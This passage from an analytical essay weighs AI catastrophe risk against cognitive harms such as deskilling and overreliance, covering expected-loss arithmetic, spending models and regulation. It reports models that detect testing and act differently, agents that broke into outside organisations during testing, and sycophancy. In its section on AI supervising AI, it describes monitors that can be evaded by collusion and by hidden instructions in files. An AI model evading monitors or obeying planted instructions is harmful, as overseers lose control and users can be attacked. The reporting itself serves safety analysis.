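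Experts may have ranked it low because they think the loss is much smaller than 1%, or because the scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but not the ability to learn or to judge. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same panel to name the three risks that worried them most, without the scale, overreliance came eighth. They suggest that the experts may have been weighing things the scale missed, or that people find some risks outside their own field more striking.

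### Why the larger problem may not deserve the next pound

Now suppose the probability of the catastrophe is 2%. Its expected loss is then 800 million healthy life-years, nearly seven times the cognitive loss. What a government gets for its money depends on how much of each loss the money removes, so putting everything into preventing catastrophe because its expected loss is larger could be a mistake.

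| | Catastrophe | Cognitive harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 800 million | 120 million |
| Share that one unit of effort removes | One hundredth | One fifth |
| Healthy life-years saved | 8 million | 24 million |

Suppose a fixed sum of money cuts the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1.98%, while the same sum spent on cognitive harm prevents three times as much expected harm. That could happen if cognitive harm has a cheap remedy that nobody has tried on a large scale. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school trial may be one, but removing a fifth of the harm worldwide would be far harder than doing so in one school.

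The marginal gain, or the benefit from one more unit of effort, usually shrinks as the easy work gets done. If each further unit removes a fifth of the remaining cognitive loss, successive units save 24 million, 19 million, 15 million, 12 million, 10 million and just under 8 million. The sixth unit would therefore be better spent on preventing catastrophe. A government with five units to spend should put all of them into cognitive harm. If it has 100 units, and each one spent on catastrophe removes a hundredth of the remaining risk, it should put 91 into preventing catastrophe and 9 into cognitive harm. A small charity and a large state could therefore choose different priorities even if they agreed on every number.

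A programme cannot save more than the total harm a problem causes, which on the cognitive side is 120 million healthy life-years. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. If measures cut the 2% risk in the example by the same proportion, they would save about 340 million healthy life-years. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts did not rate how easy each risk would be to reduce, and that the estimates for the largest risks may have fallen most just because they had the most room to fall.

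Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts effectiveness into an explicit rule. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his model asks what share of income, s, a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious value. He takes the risk as 1% and values a remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, because American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives spending of 1.8% of income. In his full model, where effectiveness depends on how much a society already spends, this rises to 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly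 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

In Jones's model, a society would do best to spend nothing on a 1% risk of extinction if spending were five times less effective. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so his results depend on what he assumed.

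Jones compares safety spending only with ordinary consumption, so he doesn't ask whether the money would do more good against another harm. His $10 million value of life can be applied to cognitive harm too. Spread over 40 years, it comes to $250,000 a year, so an American should be willing to pay about $2,500 a year, roughly 3% of GDP per person, to avoid a 1% loss of health. If cognitive harm were that large, the reasoning that justifies large spending on extinction risk would also justify substantial spending on cognitive harm, provided that the spending worked.

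### What a healthy life-year leaves out

People care about understanding their own lives and making their own decisions, even when doing so doesn't make them healthier. Someone who lets a chatbot choose her career, her politics and the wording of her apologies might count as perfectly healthy in a survey that asks which of two people is healthier, and her disability weight would then be zero. Anyone who thinks she has lost something important has to add a value that disability weights leave out, and people will disagree about how large it should be.

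Even for recognised conditions, weights for mental ability are unstable. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* reports that weights for intellectual disability seem to depend greatly on the training and experience of whoever assigns them. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, borderline intellectual disability received a weight of 0.304 and severe intellectual disability only 0.040, though the severe condition should have the higher weight. If people can't weight a severe disability reliably, they are unlikely to agree on whether a mild loss of judgement should be weighted at 1% or 5%. That difference alone raises the break-even probability from 0.3% to 1.5%.

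The unit also allows many tiny losses to outweigh a smaller number of deaths. In the example, sparing 1.2 billion people a loss comparable to slightly poor hearing for ten years would be worth the lives of three million people. Many would reject that trade whatever the numbers. Some moral philosophers hold that minor burdens never add up to something as bad as a death, no matter how many people bear them. On that view, the cognitive loss counts for much less than 120 million, unless it is severe for some people, as when a user can no longer tell what is real. On the same view, a billion deaths are worse than a million because of what each person loses, not only because the sum is larger.

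The calculation also ignores what people gain from AI. If a chatbot's help with work, study and medical questions improves a user's life by 3% a year while weakening her judgement by 1%, she is better off using it. That is a good reason not to ban chatbots, but the whole 1% is still worth preventing if a design change can remove the harm and keep the benefit. Benefits count against an effort to reduce harm only when the effort would also reduce those benefits.

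The benefits of AI also affect how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting. Jones (2025), in slides on the economics of AI, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. In his model, people who are not very averse to risk should accept a 33% chance of death. With more aversion to risk, the acceptable chance drops to 2% or less, because rich people gain little from buying more and would rather have more years of life. But if AI also cut death rates in half, by curing diseases such as cancer, even very cautious people should accept a 25% chance.

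That last result holds because, for one person, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad. This reasoning doesn't apply to humanity as a whole. If a quarter of all people die of cancer, the rest survive and have children, but if everyone dies, there are no future generations. Jones's figures therefore depend on giving no weight to people not yet born.

### Harms that people can't undo

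Two harms of equal size can differ in whether anyone can stop them partway. If teachers notice after three years that pupils are learning less and change how they use AI, the loss in the example falls from 120 million to 36 million. A released pathogen gives no such chance to limit the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this difference to define its categories. It calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and it separates such risks from threats that could permanently derail civilisation. The catastrophe in the example, which kills about an eighth of humanity, is recoverable.

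The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for caution beyond the expected loss, because acting now can keep choices open. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that when a technology's harms can't be reversed, it can be best to delay adopting it even if its benefits are large, because waiting lets people learn more before committing. That argument favours the catastrophe framing, but some cognitive harm is also hard to reverse. An adult who has forgotten statistics can relearn it in a few months, but someone who left school unable to write may never have the time to learn.

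Weaker judgement could also make catastrophe more likely, and even a very small effect would matter. If cognitive harm raised the probability from 2% to 2.3%, it would add 120 million healthy life-years to the expected loss. That is as much as all the direct harm to users, so counting only the direct harm would miss half the total. Reducing cognitive harm by a fifth would then save 48 million healthy life-years instead of 24 million, assuming the extra risk fell in proportion. Nobody has measured such an effect, and AI could instead lower the risk if it helps people find errors.

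### People alive today and people not yet born

Many advocates of the catastrophe framing argue that extinction would be a loss to every later generation as well as to the people who died. Critics reply that someone who never exists can't lose anything. Forecasts can't settle this moral question, but the answer has large practical effects. When Jones gives weight to future people equal in number to the present population, the best spending in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

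His figure of 15.8% counts only people alive today, so the case for spending to prevent catastrophe doesn't depend on valuing people who aren't born yet. People who dislike arguments about trillions of future lives would need another reason to reject it.

Whether future generations tip the balance towards catastrophe depends on whether cognitive harm is permanent. Cognitive harm could reach them too, if children inherit less knowledge and fewer teachers who can pass it on. Suppose that everyone in every generation lost 1% of their healthy life-years for as long as humanity lasted. If the population stayed constant, the total loss would be as bad as a 1% chance of extinction today, however long the future lasted, because a longer future increases both losses in the same proportion. If only 1.2 billion out of 8 billion people were affected, the equivalent chance of extinction would be 0.15%.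 If the loss lasted only ten years, extinction would outweigh it by far more as the future grew longer. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the collapse of knowledge is permanent unless someone intervenes or experienced experts keep passing on what they know.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect arguments that present problems such as biased algorithms, lost privacy and unemployment should take precedence over machines that don't exist yet. They reply that we don't have to choose between the two, and that a safe superintelligence might solve the other problems as well. But a limited budget often does force a choice, and the promise of a later solution is little help to someone who has lost her job to a faulty algorithm. They also quote a better argument, about when to start safety work. If the dangers prove easy to avert, we lose little by starting early, but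 if they are difficult, we lose a great deal by starting late.

An expected-loss calculation also leaves out who caused the harm. If a company's chatbot encouraged a user's delusion, she can reasonably demand that the company put things right, even if the same money would save more healthy life-years elsewhere. People usually think of this as a debt the company owes her. Such a debt gives companies a duty to the people they have harmed, but it is little help in deciding how a government should divide its research budget.

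### Whether a small chance is enough

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that the editors overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can ignore it. Extinction is about as bad as a failure can be, so anyone who dismisses the risk needs to be extremely sure that it won't happen. The editors could not have been that sure when leading scientists were warning of it.

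One of the two possible errors would do more harm than the other, and Price thinks the burden of proof should reflect that. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Price's main historical example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make a seal fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which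 has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

An obvious objection to Price's argument is that if a tiny probability is enough whenever the claimed harm is large, anyone can demand attention for anything by making the threat bigger. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the objection as fair and gives two answers. He says people should listen to those with relevant expertise, which excludes most invented threats. He also says the probabilities that AI researchers give are not tiny, so the objection doesn't apply to AI.

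His second answer is enough to show that AI risk deserves attention, but it changes the argument. A risk of a few per cent would concern anyone, so he no longer needs the claim that even a minute probability matters. The aviation standard still depends on that claim. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, with 40 years left each, is an expected loss of only 32,000 healthy life-years, less than a thousandth of the cognitive loss in the example. Counting only people alive today, that risk would matter very little compared with many ordinary problems. Treating it as urgent requires either giving great weight to future generations or using a rule that goes beyond expected losses. It is also unclear what counts as a "flight" for AI, and the standard means very different things depending on whether it applies to each new model, each year or the whole century.

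The rule also has consequences that Price doesn't discuss. If a vast harm needs only a small probability to deserve attention, then the possibility that people everywhere permanently lose the ability to correct their mistakes deserves attention too. Critics who dismiss that possibility as speculation while insisting on attention to AI takeover would be breaking the same rule. People can use the rule to decide which risks to take seriously, but not how much to spend on each. Price recommends working on both the immediate and the long-term risks.

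### When nobody knows the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, dispute the reply that the probabilities are not tiny. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroids because small ones hit the Earth often enough to show how frequency falls with size, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

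A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for an entire career without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

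Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the opposite side from Price. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing open models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't enough. Price is discussing whether to take a risk seriously, which requires little sacrifice, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing whether to restrict AI, which may require a lot. One can consistently think that a 1% guess justifies research, monitoring and debate, but that a ban needs better evidence. The two sides conflict over measures in between, where the sacrifice is moderate and the benefit uncertain.

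A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that writing beliefs down as probabilities makes forecasters accountable and can complement other tools, such as scenario planning. This argument is more convincing for forecasts of AI progress, which people can check within a few years, than for forecasts of extinction. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter wants them to help if the risk is high, too.

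The figure for cognitive harm in the example is also a guess, no better founded than most estimates of the probability of extinction. But researchers could measure it by asking people how much they would give up to avoid the losses that long trials find, whereas no experiment can narrow the range of extinction estimates in the same way. If the figure were 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even probability would fall to 0.03%, and many more people would agree that catastrophe is the larger problem.

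## What each framing asks laboratories and governments to do

The two framings call for different tests of an AI model. People who fear a catastrophe want to know, before release, what the model could do on its own or if the most dangerous people used it. Testing for cognitive harm has to wait until after release, because it means finding out what users can still do without the model a year later.

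| | Catastrophe framing | Cognitive-harm framing |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Can the model help someone make a weapon, attack a network or evade its operators? | Can users still do the task alone months later? |
| Limits on the product | Refusals, vetted access, protection against theft | No designs that manipulate people or make them dependent |
| Response to a bad result | Delay the release or pause training until safeguards improve | Change how the assistant behaves, or restrict its use by children |
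| After release | Incident reports, monitoring for misuse | Long studies of users, schools and workplaces |

Many leading AI developers already follow part of the catastrophe agenda through if-then commitments. A company promises in advance to add specific safeguards if tests show that a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing such risks. It recommends thinking of safeguards as layers, or "defence in depth". Someone who gets past a chatbot's refusals would still need laboratory materials to make a pathogen, and governments can control those separately.

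Security is on the list because a thief who copied a model could run it without any refusals. Pausing training is the most drastic measure, but unlike limits on release, it addresses the danger a model poses before it is released. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them, so keeping them from the public would not have prevented the break-ins.

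These measures have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

Incident reporting works best for harms that have a date and a victim. A hospital can report a break-in, and a family can report a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, but nobody files a report when a student fails to learn to write. The European Union (EU) will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, although an amending law postponed the duties on such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

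The cognitive-harm agenda depends on trials long enough to detect a lasting cognitive loss. It also calls for rules on AI in schools, where practice is uneven. In a survey of European secondary schools, 38% had set rules on AI and 16% had banned it, while 31% of students were using it to produce complete solutions. These figures come from a preliminary report published in July by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly.

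The Panel opposes banning children from generative AI, because a ban would block useful applications in education and health care and would do nothing for adults. The Turkish school trial supports a narrower rule. The same model harmed pupils' exam results when it gave answers freely and did no detectable harm when it gave hints, so a school could regulate which kind of assistant pupils use while they practise. Teaching pupils about AI is a weaker remedy on its own, because pupils in the trial didn't notice they had learned less, and the Panel says there has been little rigorous evaluation of existing AI literacy programmes.

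### How official bodies sort the risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use (including manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks to the labour market and human autonomy. Under autonomy, they cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. It keeps human autonomy, so this group, at least, no longer treats cognitive harm as a distraction from frontier risks.

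Layered safeguards offer much less protection against the erosion of human thinking. Bengio and colleagues say that defence in depth may play a smaller role in managing systemic risks than in preventing accidents and misuse. This is probably because each layer has to stop something identifiable, such as a request for a toxin or an order for a reagent, and no single request causes the harm when millions of people each practise thinking a little less.

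Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but its remit is wider and includes jobs, human rights and the environment. The General Assembly limited the Panel to civilian uses, which excludes military AI. The Panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also calls sycophancy a systemic risk, links it to several deaths, and devotes a chapter to culture, autonomy and child safety.

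The Panel's report barely mentions deskilling. The Panel says in one line that cognitive offloading can undermine critical thinking, and asks in its economic chapter whether AI raises productivity or "de-skills work". It discusses learning most fully in its summary of the Turkish trial, which it presents as evidence about "durable learning" and long-term skill. The trial cannot show that, because pupils sat the exam in the same session in which they practised. The Panel should have caught this, since it has a mandate to separate strong evidence from weak.

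When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the preliminary report, he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Panel itself is more cautious. It lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including central claims of both framings. One is how far AI increases the risk that non-state groups will deliberately cause pandemics. Another is how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on a whole society.

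Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or respond too late if they wait. The dilemma is harder to resolve for a pathogen than for school policy, because a school can drop a bad rule after a year. A school can therefore act on weak evidence as long as it measures the result.

Researchers had named the missing harm well before these reports. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification drawn from many earlier lists of AI risks, has separate entries for overreliance and loss of human agency. The second includes the possibility that people will do less creative and analytical thinking once AI does such tasks for them.

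### Rules on manipulation, and the gap where deskilling should be

Manipulation has received the most official attention of all the harms to belief and judgement. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control.

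The Act's ban covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company could break the law without setting out to create dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard therefore read the ban too narrowly when they argue that it would not cover addiction to chatbots because nobody intends the subliminal influence that causes it. But a regulator would still have to show a forbidden technique and significant harm. A chatbot that correctly answers every homework question uses no such technique, so the ban would not apply even if a pupil learned nothing from it.

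OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage policies such as limits on political campaigning. That September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which would trigger stronger safeguards if a model could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour on a severe scale. The experiments on persuasion give some support to OpenAI's decision, since more than half of a conversation's immediate effect had faded a month later, and few voters will have a long argument with a chatbot. They give less support to leaving the matter to companies, because a company's choice of which positions its own chatbot will argue for could be the most influential choice of all.

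China has gone furthest in regulating dependence on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe its 2026 measures on services that imitate human interaction, which include assessments of mental-health risk, limits on time spent, and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. The rules took effect on 15 July, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Time limits and reminders address attachment to an artificial companion, but they would do little for an office worker who knows she is using a machine and still can't write a report without it.

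| Harm | Government rules | Company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of many people | EU ban on certain techniques; EU code of practice | A threshold at Google DeepMind; usage rules at OpenAI |
| Emotional dependence | China's 2026 rules; the EU ban in severe cases | OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |
| Accepting wrong answers without checking | EU duty to teach staff about AI, which the European Commission proposed easing in 2025 | Tests of the model's accuracy, rarely of whether users check |
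| Deskilling and failure to acquire skill | Scattered school policies | Almost nothing |

The last row matches what Chalkidis and Søgaard found when they searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The developers had discussed hate speech, weapons and factual errors for years but had paid little attention to loss of skill. Keyword searches can miss a topic that a company discusses in other words, and they cannot detect unpublished safety work.

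### Assistants that make people think

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant asks questions that keep the user working on a problem instead of giving a finished answer. They tried a simple version by instructing DeepSeek V3.2 to balance users' requests against protecting their mental abilities, and to prefer questions to long answers. When a user asked for a recipe, the chatbot without the instruction wrote a long reply at once. With the instruction, it asked questions that made her think about what she wanted and check which ingredients she had.

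This shows that the behaviour is easy to produce, but not that people learn more from it. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried only three toy examples and say that researchers still have to test the effects. The best available evidence comes from the hint-giving tutor in Turkey, which prevented the harm but did not improve exam results. Those students also had no choice of tutor, whereas an adult who wants a recipe can use a chatbot that simply gives her one. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the people offered a choice preferred the flattering chatbot.

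Chalkidis and Søgaard also want assistants to encourage people to stop using them. An assistant could suggest a break, or shut down after a time limit. They expect addicted users to ignore suggestions, much as smokers ignore warnings on packets. They point out that companies already cut off users of free plans to save money, and that Anthropic lets some models end conversations out of concern for the models' possible welfare.

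The case for hard limits on chatbot use needs better evidence. Fang and her colleagues found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. A limit might therefore help people whom the chatbot has drawn away from their friends, or it might take away a lonely person's only conversation that day. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning different limits to volunteers.

A more ambitious proposal is to change what companies train assistants to maximise. Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, say that current training is short-sighted because it rewards answers that people like at the moment they read them. They want training to take account of how repeated use affects people over months and years. They set out the problem without giving a formula, but a simple version would be:

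score = approval now + k × unaided performance later

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete answer scores 0.9 for user approval and the user then scores 0.5 working on her own next month. A hint scores 0.6 for approval, but she then scores 0.7 on her own. If k is the weight on her later score, the complete answer has the higher total when k is below 1.5, and the hint does when k is above 1.5. A company that chooses k decides how much of the user's present convenience to sacrifice for a skill she may not want.

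Denton and colleagues recognise this as a problem of paternalism. People and cultures disagree about what a good life requires. An accountant who asks for a translated email doesn't need a language lesson. Letting users turn on a teaching mode would respect their choices, but pupils who ask "What is the answer?" are unlikely to turn it on. The strongest case for imposing it is in schools, where adults already require children to practise things they would rather skip.

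Measurement is just as difficult. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people are expensive, and so slow that the results usually arrive after the company has trained the model. Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of one chatbot's behaviour from everything else in a person's life. Substitute measures can go wrong too. Denton and colleagues recall that recommendation platforms moved from counting clicks to optimising "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back. An addictive product scores very well on that measure. Unaided performance on a task would be a better target, at least for skills that can be tested.

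### Measures that serve both agendas

Both sides should find reducing sycophancy the easiest measure to support. A less sycophantic assistant gives better advice to someone in a quarrel or a delusion. It is also more useful for catching mistakes, since a reviewer that agrees with whatever it reads won't catch any. The Panel calls sycophancy an alignment and security failure that attackers can exploit. Companies lose some repeat use when they reduce it, because users like flattery and return for it.

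Both sides also need trials with people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do with AI, and the Turkish school trial measured what pupils could do after losing access to it. The designs are similar enough that a government institute could combine them. Testing the same people with and without the assistant would show how much it improves their abilities while they use it and how much of that gain they keep.

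The combination would also expose a conflict, because an assistant that leaves its users more capable is better when the subject is mathematics but worse when it is dangerous biology. A person who has learned a dangerous technique still knows it after the company closes her account, so teaching assistants would still need to refuse the topics that catastrophe tests identify as dangerous.

### Measures that trade off

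Other proposals help one group of people at another's expense, and some would advance one agenda while setting back the other.

| Measure | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Slower release | Defenders who can repair weaknesses first; researchers who need time | People who would have benefited sooner; organisations without early access |
| Less accurate advice | Later generations, if the theory is right | Anyone relying on the advice now |
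| Restricting open models | Possible victims of misuse | Developers who adapt the models locally; users who want to keep their data private |
| Monitoring conversations | Possible victims of attacks; some users in crisis | Users who lose privacy; people whom the system wrongly flags |
| AI that supervises AI | Organisations with more output than people can read | Junior staff who would have learned by checking |

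The best evidence for slower release comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The Panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. But organisations without access, such as a small hospital or a poorer country's power company, could not use the model to search their own systems.

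Slower release would do less to reduce cognitive harm, because models that can do a student's homework have been available for years; the Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in 2023. A delay would help only if researchers used the time to test the next product, and a one-year trial of every model would delay medical and scientific uses as well as harmful ones. Trials that compare types of design, such as hints and full answers, would stay useful longer than trials of a particular model.

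Limiting the accuracy of advice has the weakest evidence of the five. The idea comes from the economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which slightly worse advice keeps people learning and so preserves shared knowledge. Nobody has tested it on real users, and the harm would be immediate. As an example of how inaccurate output can affect people who can't check it, the Panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that told patients they had received intravenous "insecticides" where it should have said antibiotics.

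An assistant can have people do more of the work without giving them wrong answers, as the hint-giving tutor did. Similarly, a company can refuse a few dangerous questions about pathogens and answer all other questions accurately. Both approaches are better than adding random errors, which would do the most harm to the most trusting users.

The argument over open models is more evenly balanced. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back, see what people do with it, or prevent them from removing its safeguards. The Panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse of such models as "almost none". It rates their control over closed models as the maximum available but "currently insufficient", so closing a model reduces the risk without eliminating it. But there is little evidence that open models have already made mass-casualty attacks more likely.

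The benefits of open models are easier to see. Developers in poorer countries have adapted them to predict crop yields and read medical images, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records abroad. A school could build its own tutor that gives hints, though a company could just as easily build a companion that flatters its users. Open models may also protect shared knowledge. In theoretical work by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, separate AI systems trained by people who know each subject do better than a single global system. A ban on open models would push people towards a few global systems.

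A sensible compromise would restrict only models that tests show can help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond a set threshold. This would not limit AI persuasion, since Hackenburg's team made a small downloadable model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Manipulation needs rules on how campaigns and companies use AI, because rules based on a model's size or openness would miss it.

Anthropic monitored conversations and found the scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Monitoring could also help users in distress. The Panel describes a mother's testimony to the US Congress that a chatbot neither suggested professional help nor alerted anyone when her 14-year-old son disclosed severe distress. He later killed himself. The Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults have used chatbots for therapy or companionship, so companies would be searching some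 of people's most private conversations.

When a danger is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users, applied to 1.2 billion weekly users, gives 1.8 million people at risk. The detector would correctly flag about 1.6 million of them and wrongly flag about 12 million other users, so only about one alert in eight would be right. That error rate is acceptable if an alert makes the chatbot offer a helpline number, but disastrous if it sends the police. Weapons work is far rarer than suicidal planning, so an even larger share of the alerts would be false, and a person has to investigate before anyone acts on them.

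Companies can also study conversations in bulk without identifying anyone, as Anthropic did in its analysis of conversations with Claude. This would show whether dependence is rising across a population, which people working on cognitive harm need to know, but it would not stop an individual attacker. The Panel notes that no common standard exists for studying conversations this way while protecting privacy, and nobody can monitor an open model running on someone's own computer.

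Companies are interested in using AI to supervise AI because agents already produce more than people can read. One method trains a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Another has a second model read the first one's written reasoning. The Panel considers such methods promising, but the second works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and several agents working together could collude. Attackers could also manipulate a supervising model by hiding instructions in the files it reads. In one set of tests, this technique got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

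The Panel also reports that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the result. It recommends giving people tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement, and those that no machine can yet verify. This division makes sense for safety, but it leaves machines the easy cases that people usually learn from, so a company that adopts it would have to pay trainees to check some of those as well.

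## Whether concern about one risk reduces attention to the other

Some safety measures compete for funding, since a government can't spend the same money on guarding dangerous models and on running year-long trials in schools. The distraction hypothesis makes the broader claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from everyday harms even when nobody has to choose between two policies. If it is right, the 2023 extinction statement did some harm just by getting people to talk about catastrophe.

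Most of the well-known versions date from the months after that statement. In June 2023, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons for dropping the subject. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which brings the industry investment and weakens the case for regulating it. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI's social consequences, told the journal that letters from industry leaders settle "who counts as an expert in this conversation". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quote this line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

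Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made a similar charge in Berlin that month. According to Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, she saw an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that may never arrive. The computer scientist Deborah Raji said that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on at once. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that prioritizing hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislators' attention away from existing ones. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender pointed to wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

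Critics have continued to make this complaint since that summer, but with a newer target. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that debates about how AI affects society are being skewed by the promise that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive soon. All these critics were concerned about bias, surveillance or false information. Eisikovits is unusual in making the complaint out of concern for human judgement.

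Some people who fear catastrophe have the reverse worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that attention to modern problems too small to kill everyone derailed the effort to prevent extinction, and others think that quarrels over bias made American politicians hostile to the word "safety". They also argue that halting the development of more powerful AI would slow the growth of many present harms, while correcting a biased hiring program would do nothing to stop a takeover. Brauner and Chan are more hopeful, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent extinction threats.

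Calling one risk a "distraction" from the other makes a factual claim, that attention moves from one to the other, and a judgement, that it shouldn't. Whittaker said there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be", and if she is right, any attention to it is wasted. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would welcome a shift of attention towards it. Only the factual claim can be tested by counting things, and it comes in at least four forms.

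| What might be diverted | What distraction would look like |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job loss |
| Money | Funders cut, or fail to increase, grants for work on everyday harms |
| Research effort | Researchers leave everyday harms for catastrophe, or never take them up |
| Legislators' time | Bills on everyday harms stall while legislators debate catastrophe |

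These can come apart. Voters might care about bias as much as ever while the legislature spends its year on bioweapons.

### How talk of extinction is supposed to distract

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from statements like these. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.) Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

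- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write legislation about future AI.

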